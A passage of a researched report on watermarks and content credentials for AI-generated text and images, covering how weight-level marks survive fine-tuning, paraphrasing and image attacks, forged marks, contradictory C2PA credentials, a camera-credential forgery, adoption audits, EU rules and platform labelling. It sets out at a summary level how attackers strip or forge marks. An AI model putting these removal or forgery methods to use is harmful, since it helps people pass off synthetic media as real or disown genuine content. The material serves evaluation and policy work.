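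One way to do this is distillation. One copy of the model, the teacher, runs with the green-list rule switched on, and a second copy, the student, trains until its ordinary scores resemble the teacher's altered ones. The student then favours green tokens without needing the rule, but it learns the rule only roughly. When Xue and colleagues distilled a green list into Llama-3-8B, the chance that a marked text outscored an unmarked one fell from 99% for the teacher to 84% for the student. With a rule that depended on a longer stretch of preceding text, it was 54%, barely above the 50% that guessing would give.

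Xue and colleagues' method, OpenMark, learns the rule during training instead of fixing it in advance. A small network determines which tokens to favour after each stretch of about ten words. It trains alongside the student, so the resulting rule is one the student can learn. The developer publishes the student and keeps the small network as the detector.

GaussMark adds a little random noise to some of a model's weights and keeps a secret record of it. The noise makes the model slightly more likely to produce some texts. Given a suspect text, the detector computes how the weights would have to change to make that text more likely, and checks whether the change resembles the recorded noise.

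Two further methods change only the model's last layer, which produces the scores. One of them, Unremovable, adds a secret amount to each token's score that doesn't vary with context. It is fairly easy to remove from many open models. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models have no such component by default, so a user can spot the addition and delete it.

The other is OpenStamp, by Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*. Let h be the list of numbers with which the model represents the text so far, and U the last layer, so that the original scores are Uh. OpenStamp publishes U + ΔW instead of U, which adds ΔWh to the scores. The secret matrix ΔW combines three operations. It first maps h into a space where passages with similar meanings lie close together, then uses the position in that space to choose among a fixed set of green lists, and finally raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen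 list. A paraphrase of a passage lands near the original and therefore tends to get the same list. To check a text of T tokens, the developer compares the probabilities that the marked and original models give each token:

score = (1/T) Σ log(p_marked / p_original)

A high score means that the marked model assigns the text a higher probability than the original model does. This detector's weakness is that the typical score of unmarked text varies with the text's source. Unlike the z-score in the green-list test, the score doesn't correspond to a known rate of false alarms, so the developer has to set a threshold by trial.

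Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each of many layers contains a set of small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), te Lintelo, Wu and Picek use a method called WoE (Watermarking of Experts) to train a preference for green tokens into just three experts, which a secret seed selects. In one of their models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the three are hidden among 1,020 candidates.

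The detector runs the suspect text through the developer's own copy of the marked model to see where the router would have used one of the three experts. At those positions it counts the green tokens, H, and compares the count with what the clean model would have produced:

z = (H − Σμ) / √(Σμ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the total probability that the clean model gives to green tokens at a position. The test is the same as the earlier green-list test, except that μ replaces γ, so the expected share of green tokens can differ at each position. If "Mathematica" is green and follows "Principia", μ is close to 1 and the word adds almost no evidence. The researchers designed WoE to trace text from stolen weights, but a legitimate downloader has the same control over the model as a thief.

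### How much survives further training

Detection works well when the watermarked model has not been altered. At a false-positive rate of 1%, WoE caught 92.5% of marked texts on average across eight models, from 300 tokens. OpenMark caught 92% from 200 tokens. OpenStamp caught at least 99.9% from 200 tokens of Llama-2-7B's text. At a comparable quality of writing, Unremovable caught about 87%, and GaussMark and the distilled green list each caught about half. These rates all exceed the 39% that outside tests found for SynthID-Text at 200 tokens. However, these methods distort the model's output, which SynthID-Text is designed to avoid. WoE raised the text's perplexity, a standard measure of quality based on how hard the text is for another language model to predict, by 14%. It also lowered accuracy on standard tests by 0.4 percentage points, and by 1.8 points on programming, where there is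 less freedom to choose tokens.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text, wears these marks away. To find out why, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a marked Llama-3-8B on three kinds of text. Marked text preserved the mark, and text with the mark's token preferences reversed largely destroyed it. Ordinary text also made detection collapse, because it contains many tokens that the mark disfavours, and training on them teaches the model to use them again. A company that fine-tunes a marked model on its own customer emails would therefore weaken the mark, even if it didn't know the mark was there.

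The table gives the share of marked texts that each detector caught at a 1% false-positive rate, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and fine-tuning | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, 1,000 steps on web text | WoE | 95.3% | 60.4% |
| | GaussMark | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| | Distilled green list | 90.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 1,000 steps on web text | WoE | 91.6% | 65.5% |
| | GaussMark | 86.3% | 37.2% |
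| | Distilled green list | 85.8% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, 1,500 steps on mathematics | OpenMark | 92% | 17% |
| | Distilled green list | 83% | 8% |

WoE clearly outlasted the two older methods under the same treatment, and most of its loss came in the first 500 steps. OpenMark had already dropped to 43% after 300 steps, compared with 22% for the best competing method, and fine-tuning on programming tasks gave almost the same result as fine-tuning on mathematics. The WoE and OpenMark tests used different models, training texts and numbers of steps, so the table does not show that WoE is several times as durable as OpenMark.

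Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on web text for up to 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens, a very small amount compared with the roughly two trillion tokens used in its original training. The watermarks from all four methods they tested weakened, OpenStamp's the least. They also tried the most common kind of fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, and tested the result on two kinds of writing.

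| Method | Caught in news-style text | Caught in answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |
| Unremovable | 97% | 71% |
| Distilled green list | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |

The distilled green-list watermark survived almost intact in news-style text but had nearly disappeared from answers, which are what people mainly use such a model for. The same kind of watermark did far worse in Xue and colleagues' tests, where 300 training steps on mathematics brought it down to about 20%, even though they too tested it on continuations of web text. The damage evidently depends a great deal on how the training is done, and an attacker can choose the most damaging kind.

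Other common changes do less harm. Compressing the weights to 8 or 4 bits per number, so that a model fits on a smaller computer, left most of the marks nearly intact. WoE also survived when te Lintelo and colleagues fine-tuned a different model, Llama-3-8B, on 40,000 passages written by a marked model. The detector caught about 80% of the texts Llama then wrote. The output of a generator that was never marked directly can therefore still correlate with the key.

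An attacker who knows that a model uses WoE might try to find the three experts. Te Lintelo and colleagues tried three ways of ranking the candidates from the weights alone. In the best case for the attacker, the highest-ranked of the three experts was 17th of 104. Disabling every candidate removed the mark but lowered accuracy by five to six percentage points. Fine-tuning is a better option for the attacker because it removes a good part of the mark and may even improve the model for the attacker's purpose.

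The false-positive rates depend on the text used to calibrate the detection threshold. When te Lintelo and colleagues set the threshold using only the clean model's output, it flagged 4.7% of human texts on OLMoE, nearly five times the target. They then set it using four kinds of innocent text, including human writing and the output of another model family, which brought the rates back to about 1%. But the rate still reached 5.5% on innocent text from a model that always picked its most likely token, because the calibration had not included such text.

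A partly erased watermark is much more useful for catching someone who publishes in bulk than for judging a single text. Suppose half the texts in a collection are AI-made, all by one watermarked model that somebody has fine-tuned. If the detector catches 60% of these, a missing watermark lowers the chance that a text is AI-made from 50% to 29%. If it catches 17%, the chance falls only to 45%. But if one account posts ten independent passages from the model, even a detector that catches 17% of such passages has a 53% chance of flagging at least two. For ten passages by an honest writer, the chance is 0.4%. So even a badly weakened watermark could help a platform find a network of fake accounts.

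### Where the mark sits in an image generator

Most image generators have two parts. A generative model produces a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder turns the latent into pixels. A developer can train a watermark into either part. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta's research laboratory, compared the two approaches.

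Researchers first trained one program to hide a 64-bit message in latents and another to read it from the picture. They then trained either the generative model to produce marked latents or the decoder to turn unmarked latents into marked pictures. In their diffusion model (the type behind Stable Diffusion), the second program recovered an average of 94.8% of the bits from edited pictures when the mark was in the generative model and 96.8% when it was in the decoder, compared with 50% for guessing. Marks designed for pixels were much harder to train into the decoder, probably because they are very fine patterns that it can't reproduce well.

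Fine-tuning a generative model can weaken its watermark. Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned two generators on 50 unmarked pictures of one kind of object, as a user might to customise them. After 2,500 steps of gentle training, the watermark reader recovered 82% of the bits from the diffusion model's pictures and 76% from those of the other generator, which builds images token by token. With more aggressive training, these figures fell to 70% and 65%.

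Despite this damage, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would still catch many pictures even from the worst case, provided that nobody had edited them. If each bit of an unmarked picture has a 50% chance of matching the message, the picture would match at least 65% of 64 bits about 1% of the time, at least 70% about once in a thousand times, and at least 82% less than once in a million. But 50 pictures are a tiny training set, and someone who wanted to erase the mark would use more.

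A mark in the decoder doesn't fade this way, because fine-tuning the generative model doesn't change the decoder. But a user can replace the whole decoder with an unmarked one. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore suggest marking the generative model if an unmarked version of the decoder is already public, and marking the decoder if people are likely to keep modifying the generative model. Neither choice protects against a user who both modifies the generative model and replaces the decoder.

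### What marking the weights cannot do

An attacker who can rewrite the weights without limit can erase any watermark in them, in the extreme case by training until nothing of the original model is left. Watermarks can therefore only affect how much training removal takes and how much it damages the model. Crude methods can do a lot of damage. When Bakshi and colleagues wiped the layer that holds OpenStamp's mark and retrained it on 800 million tokens, the model still wrote gibberish, with a perplexity of 352 compared with 15 before. Attackers can avoid this damage by using ordinary fine-tuning, which removes much of the signal and leaves the model fluent.

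The larger problem is the unmarked models already in circulation. Publishing a marked version of one wouldn't help, and it would expose the mark, because subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the secret addition. For this reason, Bakshi and colleagues say OpenStamp can't be used where the original weights are public. WoE likewise depends on keeping the unmarked weights private. An attacker can also weaken a mark by blending the two versions. When Xue and colleagues mixed OpenMark's weights equally with the unmarked original's, detection fell from 92% to 28%, and detection of the best rival watermark fell to 14%.

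A developer therefore has to watermark a model before its first release and never publish the unwatermarked version. If all the leading developers did so, attackers who switched to older, unwatermarked models would give up almost no capability at first, but more with each generation as new models improved on the old ones. A single developer could undo this effect by continuing to release unwatermarked models.

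Checking a text for WoE's mark is also harder than checking for an ordinary watermark. The detector has to run each text through both the marked and the clean model, and since the clean weights are secret, only the developer can do this. A newspaper with a suspicious text would have to ask every developer. The detectors seem to rarely confuse one model's mark with another's. When Xue and colleagues marked three models separately, each detector flagged at least 90% of its own model's texts and at most 1.3% of the others'.

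### Removing the mark from the output

An attacker can also alter the finished picture or text instead of the model. According to the impossibility theorem, this always succeeds eventually under certain assumptions. Experiments from 2026 suggest that it also takes few resources for many image watermarks.

*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) tested eight image watermarks from the research literature, on both AI-generated pictures and ordinary photographs. It assumes the attacker is a casual internet user with free software, no key and no access to the detector. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection fell to near zero for five of the eight, including Meta's Pixel Seal and Video Seal. Detection never fell below 50% for two older designs, ZoDiac and RoSteALS, and results for the eighth were mixed. For most of the watermarks added after generation, the attack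 damaged the picture less than half as much as the strongest earlier attacks did.

Keeping secret which watermark a company uses is a weak defence. The attack worked best when it suited the particular watermark, but Bulychev and colleagues also trained a program to recognise which of the watermarks a picture carried from the picture alone, and it was right 88% to 95% of the time.

Newer watermarks can be easier to remove than older ones. Gesny and Giboulot tested two modern watermarks based on neural networks, Video Seal and TrustMark, and an older one based on classical signal processing, Broken-Arrows, on 200 photographs against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could erase either modern mark by changing pixel values by little more than the smallest amount an image file can store. Against Broken-Arrows, the changes had to be about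 ten times as large, even though the attacker in that test also had the secret key. An attacker who could only query the detector for a yes-or-no result also did much better against the modern marks.

Without access to the detector, the results were closer, and Video Seal did better than Broken-Arrows once the attacker accepted visible damage. Ordinary adjustments such as sharpening or brightness changes defeated none of the three watermarks. Extreme compression was the only everyday operation that worked, though Gesny and Giboulot did not test cropping or rotation. They also tried the attack from the impossibility theorem. The original version was slow on images, but a simplified one worked far better in a fraction of the time. The finding that this kind of attack was clumsy on text in 2025 may therefore not apply to images.

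Neither study tested Google's SynthID watermark for images, so their results don't show that it fails in the same way. Google doesn't publish its detector, which puts an attacker in a worse position than the one who defeated Video Seal with full knowledge of it.

The usual attack on a text watermark is to have another model paraphrase the text. One paraphrase reduced WoE's detection rate to 35% on OLMoE and 57% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and OpenMark's to 32%. OpenStamp, which was designed with paraphrasing in mind, still had a detection rate of 91% on Llama-2-7B and 79% on Mistral-7B, although the three studies used different paraphrasing models and texts.

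Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model with no watermark, paraphrased WoE's texts. Paraphrasing with Qwen, rather than generating the text with it directly, only makes sense if the watermarked model's ideas are better than Qwen's and are preserved in the paraphrase. Both conditions may well hold for a legal brief, but hardly for a product review.

### Forged watermarks

In one respect, forgery is more troubling than removal, because a forged mark gives the reader positive evidence for something false. Content whose mark has been removed looks like the many other items that carry no mark, and a careful reader concludes little from a missing mark.

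Researchers have copied image watermarks onto other pictures using image models unrelated to the one that made the mark. A forger can thus make a genuine photograph pass for AI output without access to the company's generator. Gesny and Giboulot argue that modern watermark designs are especially vulnerable to this because they have no real key. The secret is the trained detector itself, and if a company publishes the detector so that anyone can check pictures, copying the mark becomes trivial. If the company keeps the detector private, it has to check pictures for everyone else.

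Bulychev and colleagues found a related problem with claims of ownership. Their attack could make a picture carry a message of the attacker's choosing, which the software recovered perfectly in most cases. The last person to handle the picture could then claim to have made it, and the real author would have little evidence to dispute the claim.

Detectors also seem to wrongly flag pictures when nobody has forged a watermark. Google updated its SynthID detector in October 2026 after Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that it described five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the pictures said they weren't. A reader can't tell this kind of error from a forgery, and a politician accused of faking a photograph can't easily prove that either one happened.

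### A valid credential that contradicts a valid watermark

Content credentials and watermarks are separate systems, and a program normally checks one without consulting the other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, March 2026) showed that a single file can pass both checks even when they contradict each other. The researchers generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, marked them with Pixel Seal, and gave them credentials that recorded an edit in a photo program but did not mention AI. The signature was valid and the watermark was still there, so the credentials suggested human work while the watermark suggested AI.

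The signer left out the statement that AI made the picture, without breaking any cryptography. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the C2PA specification doesn't require signers to include that statement.

Anyone who checks both the credential and the watermark can easily catch the contradiction. Nemecek and colleagues wrote a joint check and ran it on 3,500 images that had a credential, a watermark, both or neither. They had first compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot 1,500 of these images. The check classified all 3,500 correctly. They knew of no checking service that checked both together, and there seems to be no good reason why the companies that already run both systems shouldn't.

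Two conditions limit what the experiment shows about real files. First, the researchers signed with a certificate they had made themselves, so an ordinary checking tool would report the credential as "valid" but not "trusted". To get a "trusted" result, a forger would need a program on C2PA's list that would sign the file without recording the use of AI. Second, the joint check succeeded because the researchers knew which watermark to look for. A real service would need access to the detectors of every developer whose pictures it might have to check.

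The joint check also doesn't help when an attacker switches to a generator that adds no watermark, because there is then no contradiction to find. Nemecek and colleagues say that an attacker who strips the watermark leaves "an observable absence", but a genuine photograph with a valid credential has no AI watermark either.

### A genuine camera credential on an AI image

A signing camera is supposed to be the strongest case for credentials because it signs the picture when it is taken, before anyone can alter it. Google built signing into its Pixel 10 phones in 2025. In the announcement, Lynch and Hanna (2025) said that the Pixel Camera app had achieved Assurance Level 2, C2PA's highest security rating, which at the time only Android apps could reach on a phone.

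In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated picture with a genuine Pixel camera credential. C2PA's checking tool accepted it as an unedited camera photograph. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026), Buchanan also linked to a YouTube video that was labeled "captured with a camera" although no camera had filmed it.

The attacker must gain full control of a phone's operating system while still passing Google's remote checks for modification. Google's servers then keep issuing the phone signing certificates. The secret key never leaves the phone's security chip, but the chip can't verify that the data it signs came from the sensor. Buchanan says he tested the attack on a Pixel 8a and a Pixel 9a, and that the means of taking such control of fully updated Pixel phones were publicly available when he wrote.

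He argues that the problem can't realistically be fixed on Android. Google can repair software flaws, but new ones keep turning up, and governments and forensics firms stockpile flaws that nobody else knows about. Hardware flaws are worse because the phones are already in use. His case is strong for well-funded attackers, who also have the most to gain from a convincing false photograph, but less clear for everyone else. A security update on one cheap Samsung phone stopped the hardware attack he had used on it, and an amateur who has to wait for the next public flaw faces a real but intermittent obstacle.

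Buchanan says the companies concerned had known of the weaknesses for at least 90 days before he published. Within hours, Google appeared to have removed the camera label from his video, probably by hand, and he replaced it with another. Neither Google nor C2PA seems to have published a formal response.

Withdrawing trust after a forgery may be difficult too. Google designed its certificates so that nobody can link two pictures from the same phone, or link a picture to its owner. This is a sensible way to protect photographers, such as those who film soldiers or the police, but it probably also means that an outsider who identifies one forged picture can't use its credential to find others from the same phone.

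Apple announced its own version, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Apple promises that it will sign the pixel data at the moment of capture. Gregory (2026) welcomes the feature in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, began building similar tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people kept claiming that real footage from Syria was fake. Buchanan, who wrote before the launch, expected Apple's control over both the phone and its software to make this kind of attack much harder. He suspected that forgers would then photograph screens instead, since a photograph of a screen would get a valid signature like any other.

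## Audits of which generators and platforms take part

How much anyone can infer from a missing mark depends on how widely generators and platforms take part. Theorems and laboratory tests don't measure this, so researchers have to try generators one by one, check the output for marks, and then follow the files to the platforms where people see them.

### Fifty image generators before the law

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) provide a baseline by testing 50 image generators before the EU required any marks. To cover the systems an ordinary person would find first, they took most of them from the top results for "AI image generation" on Google and in Apple's App Store. Another ten came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models: five much-downloaded image models that visitors could try in the browser,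 and five popular apps.

The researchers made at least two pictures with each system, including one of "a PhD student" and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They read each file's metadata, ran C2PA's checking tool and the two watermark detectors they could obtain, and searched the companies' documentation and code for any mention of marks.

Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) used some kind of machine-readable mark. The table groups the systems by the researchers' four types of business.

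| Kind of system | Tested | With a mark |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs its own model (ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney) | 10 | 8 |
| An app uses another developer's model and names it (Bing Image Creator, Canva) | 15 | 6 |
| Visitors run an open model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| An app uses a model that it does not name | 15 | 3 |

Most companies with their own model took part, but most of those building on somebody else's did not. The figure of 38% overstates the protection, because five of the 19 systems marked only some of their pictures and eleven relied on metadata, which a screenshot removes. Only eight had an invisible watermark.

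Six of those eight watermarks may have been accidental. The apps' makers didn't mention them, and they came from a free software library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two developers of open-weight image models, use with their own models. Many other apps built on these developers' models had no detectable watermark, so it had evidently been lost or removed somewhere between the developer and the app. None of the five open models the researchers tried directly on Hugging Face produced a watermarked image.

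The audit may have missed some marks, since a company can keep its detector private. It also counted systems rather than pictures. ChatGPT and Gemini surely produce far more pictures than most of the small apps on the list, so coverage of ordinary AI pictures was probably higher than 38%. But the count of systems is more useful for judging how easily somebody could avoid marks. Thirty-one of the 50 easiest generators to find added no mark that the researchers could detect, so an attacker might need only one web search to switch to an unmarked generator, without installing an open-weight model.

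Visible labels were even rarer. Four systems put one on every picture, and another five added one that users could remove, in some cases by paying for a subscription.

### What the EU now requires

Before August 2026, companies chose whether to mark their output. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies did so partly to keep AI pictures out of their own platforms and training data. But many customers want pictures that show no sign of AI.

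Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act makes marking a legal duty for providers, meaning those who offer a generative AI system under their own name. They must mark its output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December 2026 to systems that were already on the market. It also covers foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU. This matters because only three of the 40 systems that the 2025 audit found through Google and the App Store had a provider in an EU country.

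A separate rule, Article 50(4), requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to visibly disclose that they are AI-made. It exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, so it may not apply to much of what ordinary users post.

The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026. Companies sign it voluntarily. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but is not conclusive proof that it does.

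For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, signatories must apply both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because the watermark may survive when a platform strips the metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. Signatories must watermark text longer than 200 tokens, although the drafters concede that this may be less reliable than in very long text. At 200 tokens, the simple detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested caught 39% of marked passages.

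Each signatory must also offer a free detector for its own marks. Anyone who might come across the content must be able to use it, but companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as fact-checkers, regulators and researchers, until the technology improves.

A journalist with a suspicious picture would still have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories must therefore make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common access method that lets one program query many companies' detectors, put a publicly readable signpost in the file that indicates which detector to use, run a shared detector, or use an equally effective arrangement. Any of these would save journalists a lot of time, but only with content from companies that take part.

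The Code is much vaguer about how well the marks have to work. It says they should withstand ordinary processing, including screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. According to Nemecek and colleagues, paraphrasing substantially weakens text watermarks and translation destroys them. The requirement again applies only as far as technically feasible, and the Code sets no minimum detection rate. Until common benchmarks exist, each company tests its marks against its own benchmarks.

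### How the rules treat open models

Article 50(2) applies to AI systems, which people can use directly, not to the models inside them. A model becomes a system when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. Open-source systems are not exempt, so a company that builds an image app on an open-weight model must mark the app's pictures, even if the model came without a watermark. A developer that only publishes the weights has no such duty. Somebody who downloads the weights and writes a few lines of code to run them at home also seems to fall outside the rule, because nobody has supplied them with a finished system.

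The Code leaves this gap open because it does not commit developers to put marks in the weights before release. It "encourages" model developers to add model-level watermarks, but defines encouraged measures as purely voluntary. However, a developer can sign the Code specifically as a provider of models, in which case the commitments apply to its model "as appropriate". The public list of signatories does not show which developers have done so.

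The Code requires signatories to keep their signing keys secret except where this is impossible, for example when the system runs on the user's own computer. This exception is realistic, but a credential signed with a key that can't be kept secret is weak evidence.

The other provision requires signatories to forbid their users to remove or tamper with metadata marks. For systems and models under free and open-source licences, it is enough for the documentation to recommend leaving the marks alone, though providers of open-source systems must still add them. This exception will make little difference to fraud, because a fraudster is as likely to ignore a ban as a recommendation.

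Voluntary marking of open models could still help. When apps in the 2025 audit named the model they used, it nearly always came from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. If a few such developers built durable marks into new models, dozens of small apps would mark their pictures by default, and the app makers would need some effort to remove the marks. More ordinary pictures would then be marked. This would do less against deliberate attackers, who can weaken the marks by training the model further or use an older model.

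### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers, according to the European Commission. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and also Black Forest Labs, whose open-weight models many image apps use. Several other well-known companies are not on the list:

- Adobe, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI and xAI, which make image or video generators
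- ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices
- Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Kuaishou, four Chinese developers

The list of signatories is a poor guide to coverage. A company that hasn't signed still has to obey the Act if it offers its system in the EU, and it may well mark its output. Some signatories, including Lufthansa, Barcelona's provincial council and several recruitment firms, don't make a major generator.

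### Generators since August 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the audit of 50 systems since the Act's marking duty began. The closest thing to a repeat is a smaller test by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September 2026, they asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so they got 17 files.

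Fifteen of the 17 files contained a machine-readable mark. The other two, both from Luma, a video and image generator, had only a visible logo. Three of the ten tools belonged to signatories of the Code (Google, Meta and OpenAI), but six of the other seven also added machine-readable marks.

This is much higher than 38%, but the two figures describe different groups. Almost all of the ten tools in the new test came from companies with their own models, and eight of the ten such companies in the earlier audit already marked their pictures. The large gap in marking in 2025 was among small apps built on other developers' models, and no comparable figures exist for those apps after August 2026. The new test also took place during the grace period for older systems.

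The marks have improved. In 2025, the researchers found only credentials in pictures from ChatGPT and Runway, and only unsigned metadata in those from xAI's Grok. By September 2026, pictures from ChatGPT and Runway also carried Google's SynthID watermark, and Grok's files had credentials that C2PA's tool could verify. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) reports that Google had announced partnerships with OpenAI and Nvidia to spread its watermark. Journalists have fewer detectors to try when several companies share one watermark.

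Even so, the researchers could find an invisible watermark in only four of the 17 files. Others may have had one that only the company can read. As far as an outsider could tell, the other 11 marked files relied on metadata alone.

In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested 13 large providers of AI images, video and audio. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no dedicated public detector that the testers could find. Among the others, only one company's detector recognised all the pictures from its own generator. Even a robust mark doesn't protect the public if nobody outside the company can read it. These are early results, from ten days after the new laws took effect, and several companies have launched detectors since the spring.

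### Marking rules in China and California

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require AI services to add a visible label and a metadata mark, and require platforms to look for the metadata mark. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, covers only providers with at least a million users and requires them to offer a public detector. It therefore leaves out most small apps, the group least likely to mark pictures in 2025, whereas the EU's duty includes them. Another California law, signed in October 2025, will require large platforms to display any information in a file that could indicate AI generation or editing. The Chinese and Western systems also use different formats. In the September test, files from HappyHorse and the Chinese generator Kling had a metadata field named "AIGC" but no credential that C2PA's tool could read, so a platform that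 looks only for C2PA credentials will miss them.

### Marks in text

Google has watermarked text in its Gemini products since 2024, but text watermarking drew little public attention until Anthropic announced its own watermark in August 2026. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, not only in the EU, and adds content credentials where Claude processes files. It says it is working to extend marking to models it released before August.

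OpenAI had built a text watermark years earlier and decided not to release it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the company said in 2024 that people could remove the mark, that even a low rate of false alarms would wrongly flag a great many texts at its scale, and that the burden might fall hardest on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to help them write. OpenAI has since signed the Code, but MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) reported on 19 August that it had not yet announced its measures. So much AI text comes from ChatGPT that how much of it is marked depends heavily on what OpenAI does.

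Many Claude users objected that a watermark would make the model's writing worse, especially its code. If they were right, honest customers would have good reason to switch to unmarked models. Nemecek and colleagues also checked for a loss of quality when they tested SynthID-Text on Gemma and Llama.

Each prose answer was generated with the watermark, without it, and again without it using a different random seed. The watermark changed the text's predictability by 0.3% on average, well within the 5% limit set in advance. Another language model judged which of two answers was better, rating most pairs a tie and showing no clear preference overall. The watermark's effect was no greater than that of running the model again.

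The models attempted 364 programming problems, ten times each. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unwatermarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of the watermarked programs passed, compared with 63.8% of the unwatermarked ones, a small drop that is hard to attribute to chance. The complaint about quality was therefore mostly wrong about the method, although nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that Claude behaves the same way.

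The more serious weakness is that the watermark barely marks code. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with the watermark on and off, so no detector could have found a mark in them. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. A company may also switch the watermark off wherever text is very predictable, and none discloses whether it does. A generator can therefore take full part in a marking scheme for essays while its code is practically unmarked.

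Access to detection is also limited. According to a blog post by the company Switas, Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, which fits the Code's exception for text. A school could perhaps get access, but a parent or a small employer probably couldn't. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a free tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

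### What happens to marks on social media

Most people come across AI pictures and videos on social media, where a mark is useful only if the platform reads it and displays the result. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) studied the policies of 40 platforms and found nine, including Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, that said they looked for marks in uploaded files.

Early tests found that those policies had little effect in practice. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried a content credential naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight stripped the credential, so checking a downloaded copy would have returned "none found". Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

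The Washington Post also noted that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible logo nor a credential. The same model therefore took part when people used it through OpenAI's app, but not through its developer service. OpenAI seems to have fixed this at least partly, because a video that researchers made through its developer website in September 2026 had a valid credential.

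Indicator ran a larger test in October 2025, with 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 posts (33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

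Later tests found higher rates. The table compares Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) with the September 2026 test, in which Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files and checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
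| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram's rise is too large to be due to chance, but the two tests used different files. Indicator used more than 200 images and videos from three companies, while the September researchers used one or two files from each of ten companies' tools and posted from a single account. The smaller differences in the table may mean little.

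Whether a platform labelled a file depended heavily on which tool had made it. In September, the platforms labelled all seven uploads from Gemini, six of seven from Grok and four of seven from OpenAI, but only one of seven from Kling. TikTok missed both OpenAI files, although it says it reads C2PA credentials and both files had valid ones. Different formats cause some of these failures. According to *AI disclosure on social media*, by IPTC, the standards body for news metadata, Meta's AI tool marked its pictures with an IPTC metadata field. In Indicator's March test, Instagram recognised some of these pictures as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

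The September researchers also downloaded their posts to see which marks had survived. The platforms had removed most of the original metadata, but the marks that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools detect survived, which supports the EU's insistence on a second layer. TikTok consistently added a new credential to the files it had labelled so that the next platform could recognise them, but Instagram and X did not.

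YouTube has begun to rely less on marks. In May 2026 it introduced its own system for detecting AI content, and in September it labelled the Luma video even though the file had no machine-readable mark. Such a system can in principle catch output from generators that don't take part, but it can also mislabel genuine footage. YouTube lets creators, and so presumably attackers, remove these labels, though not the ones based on more reliable signals.

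### Labels on real posts

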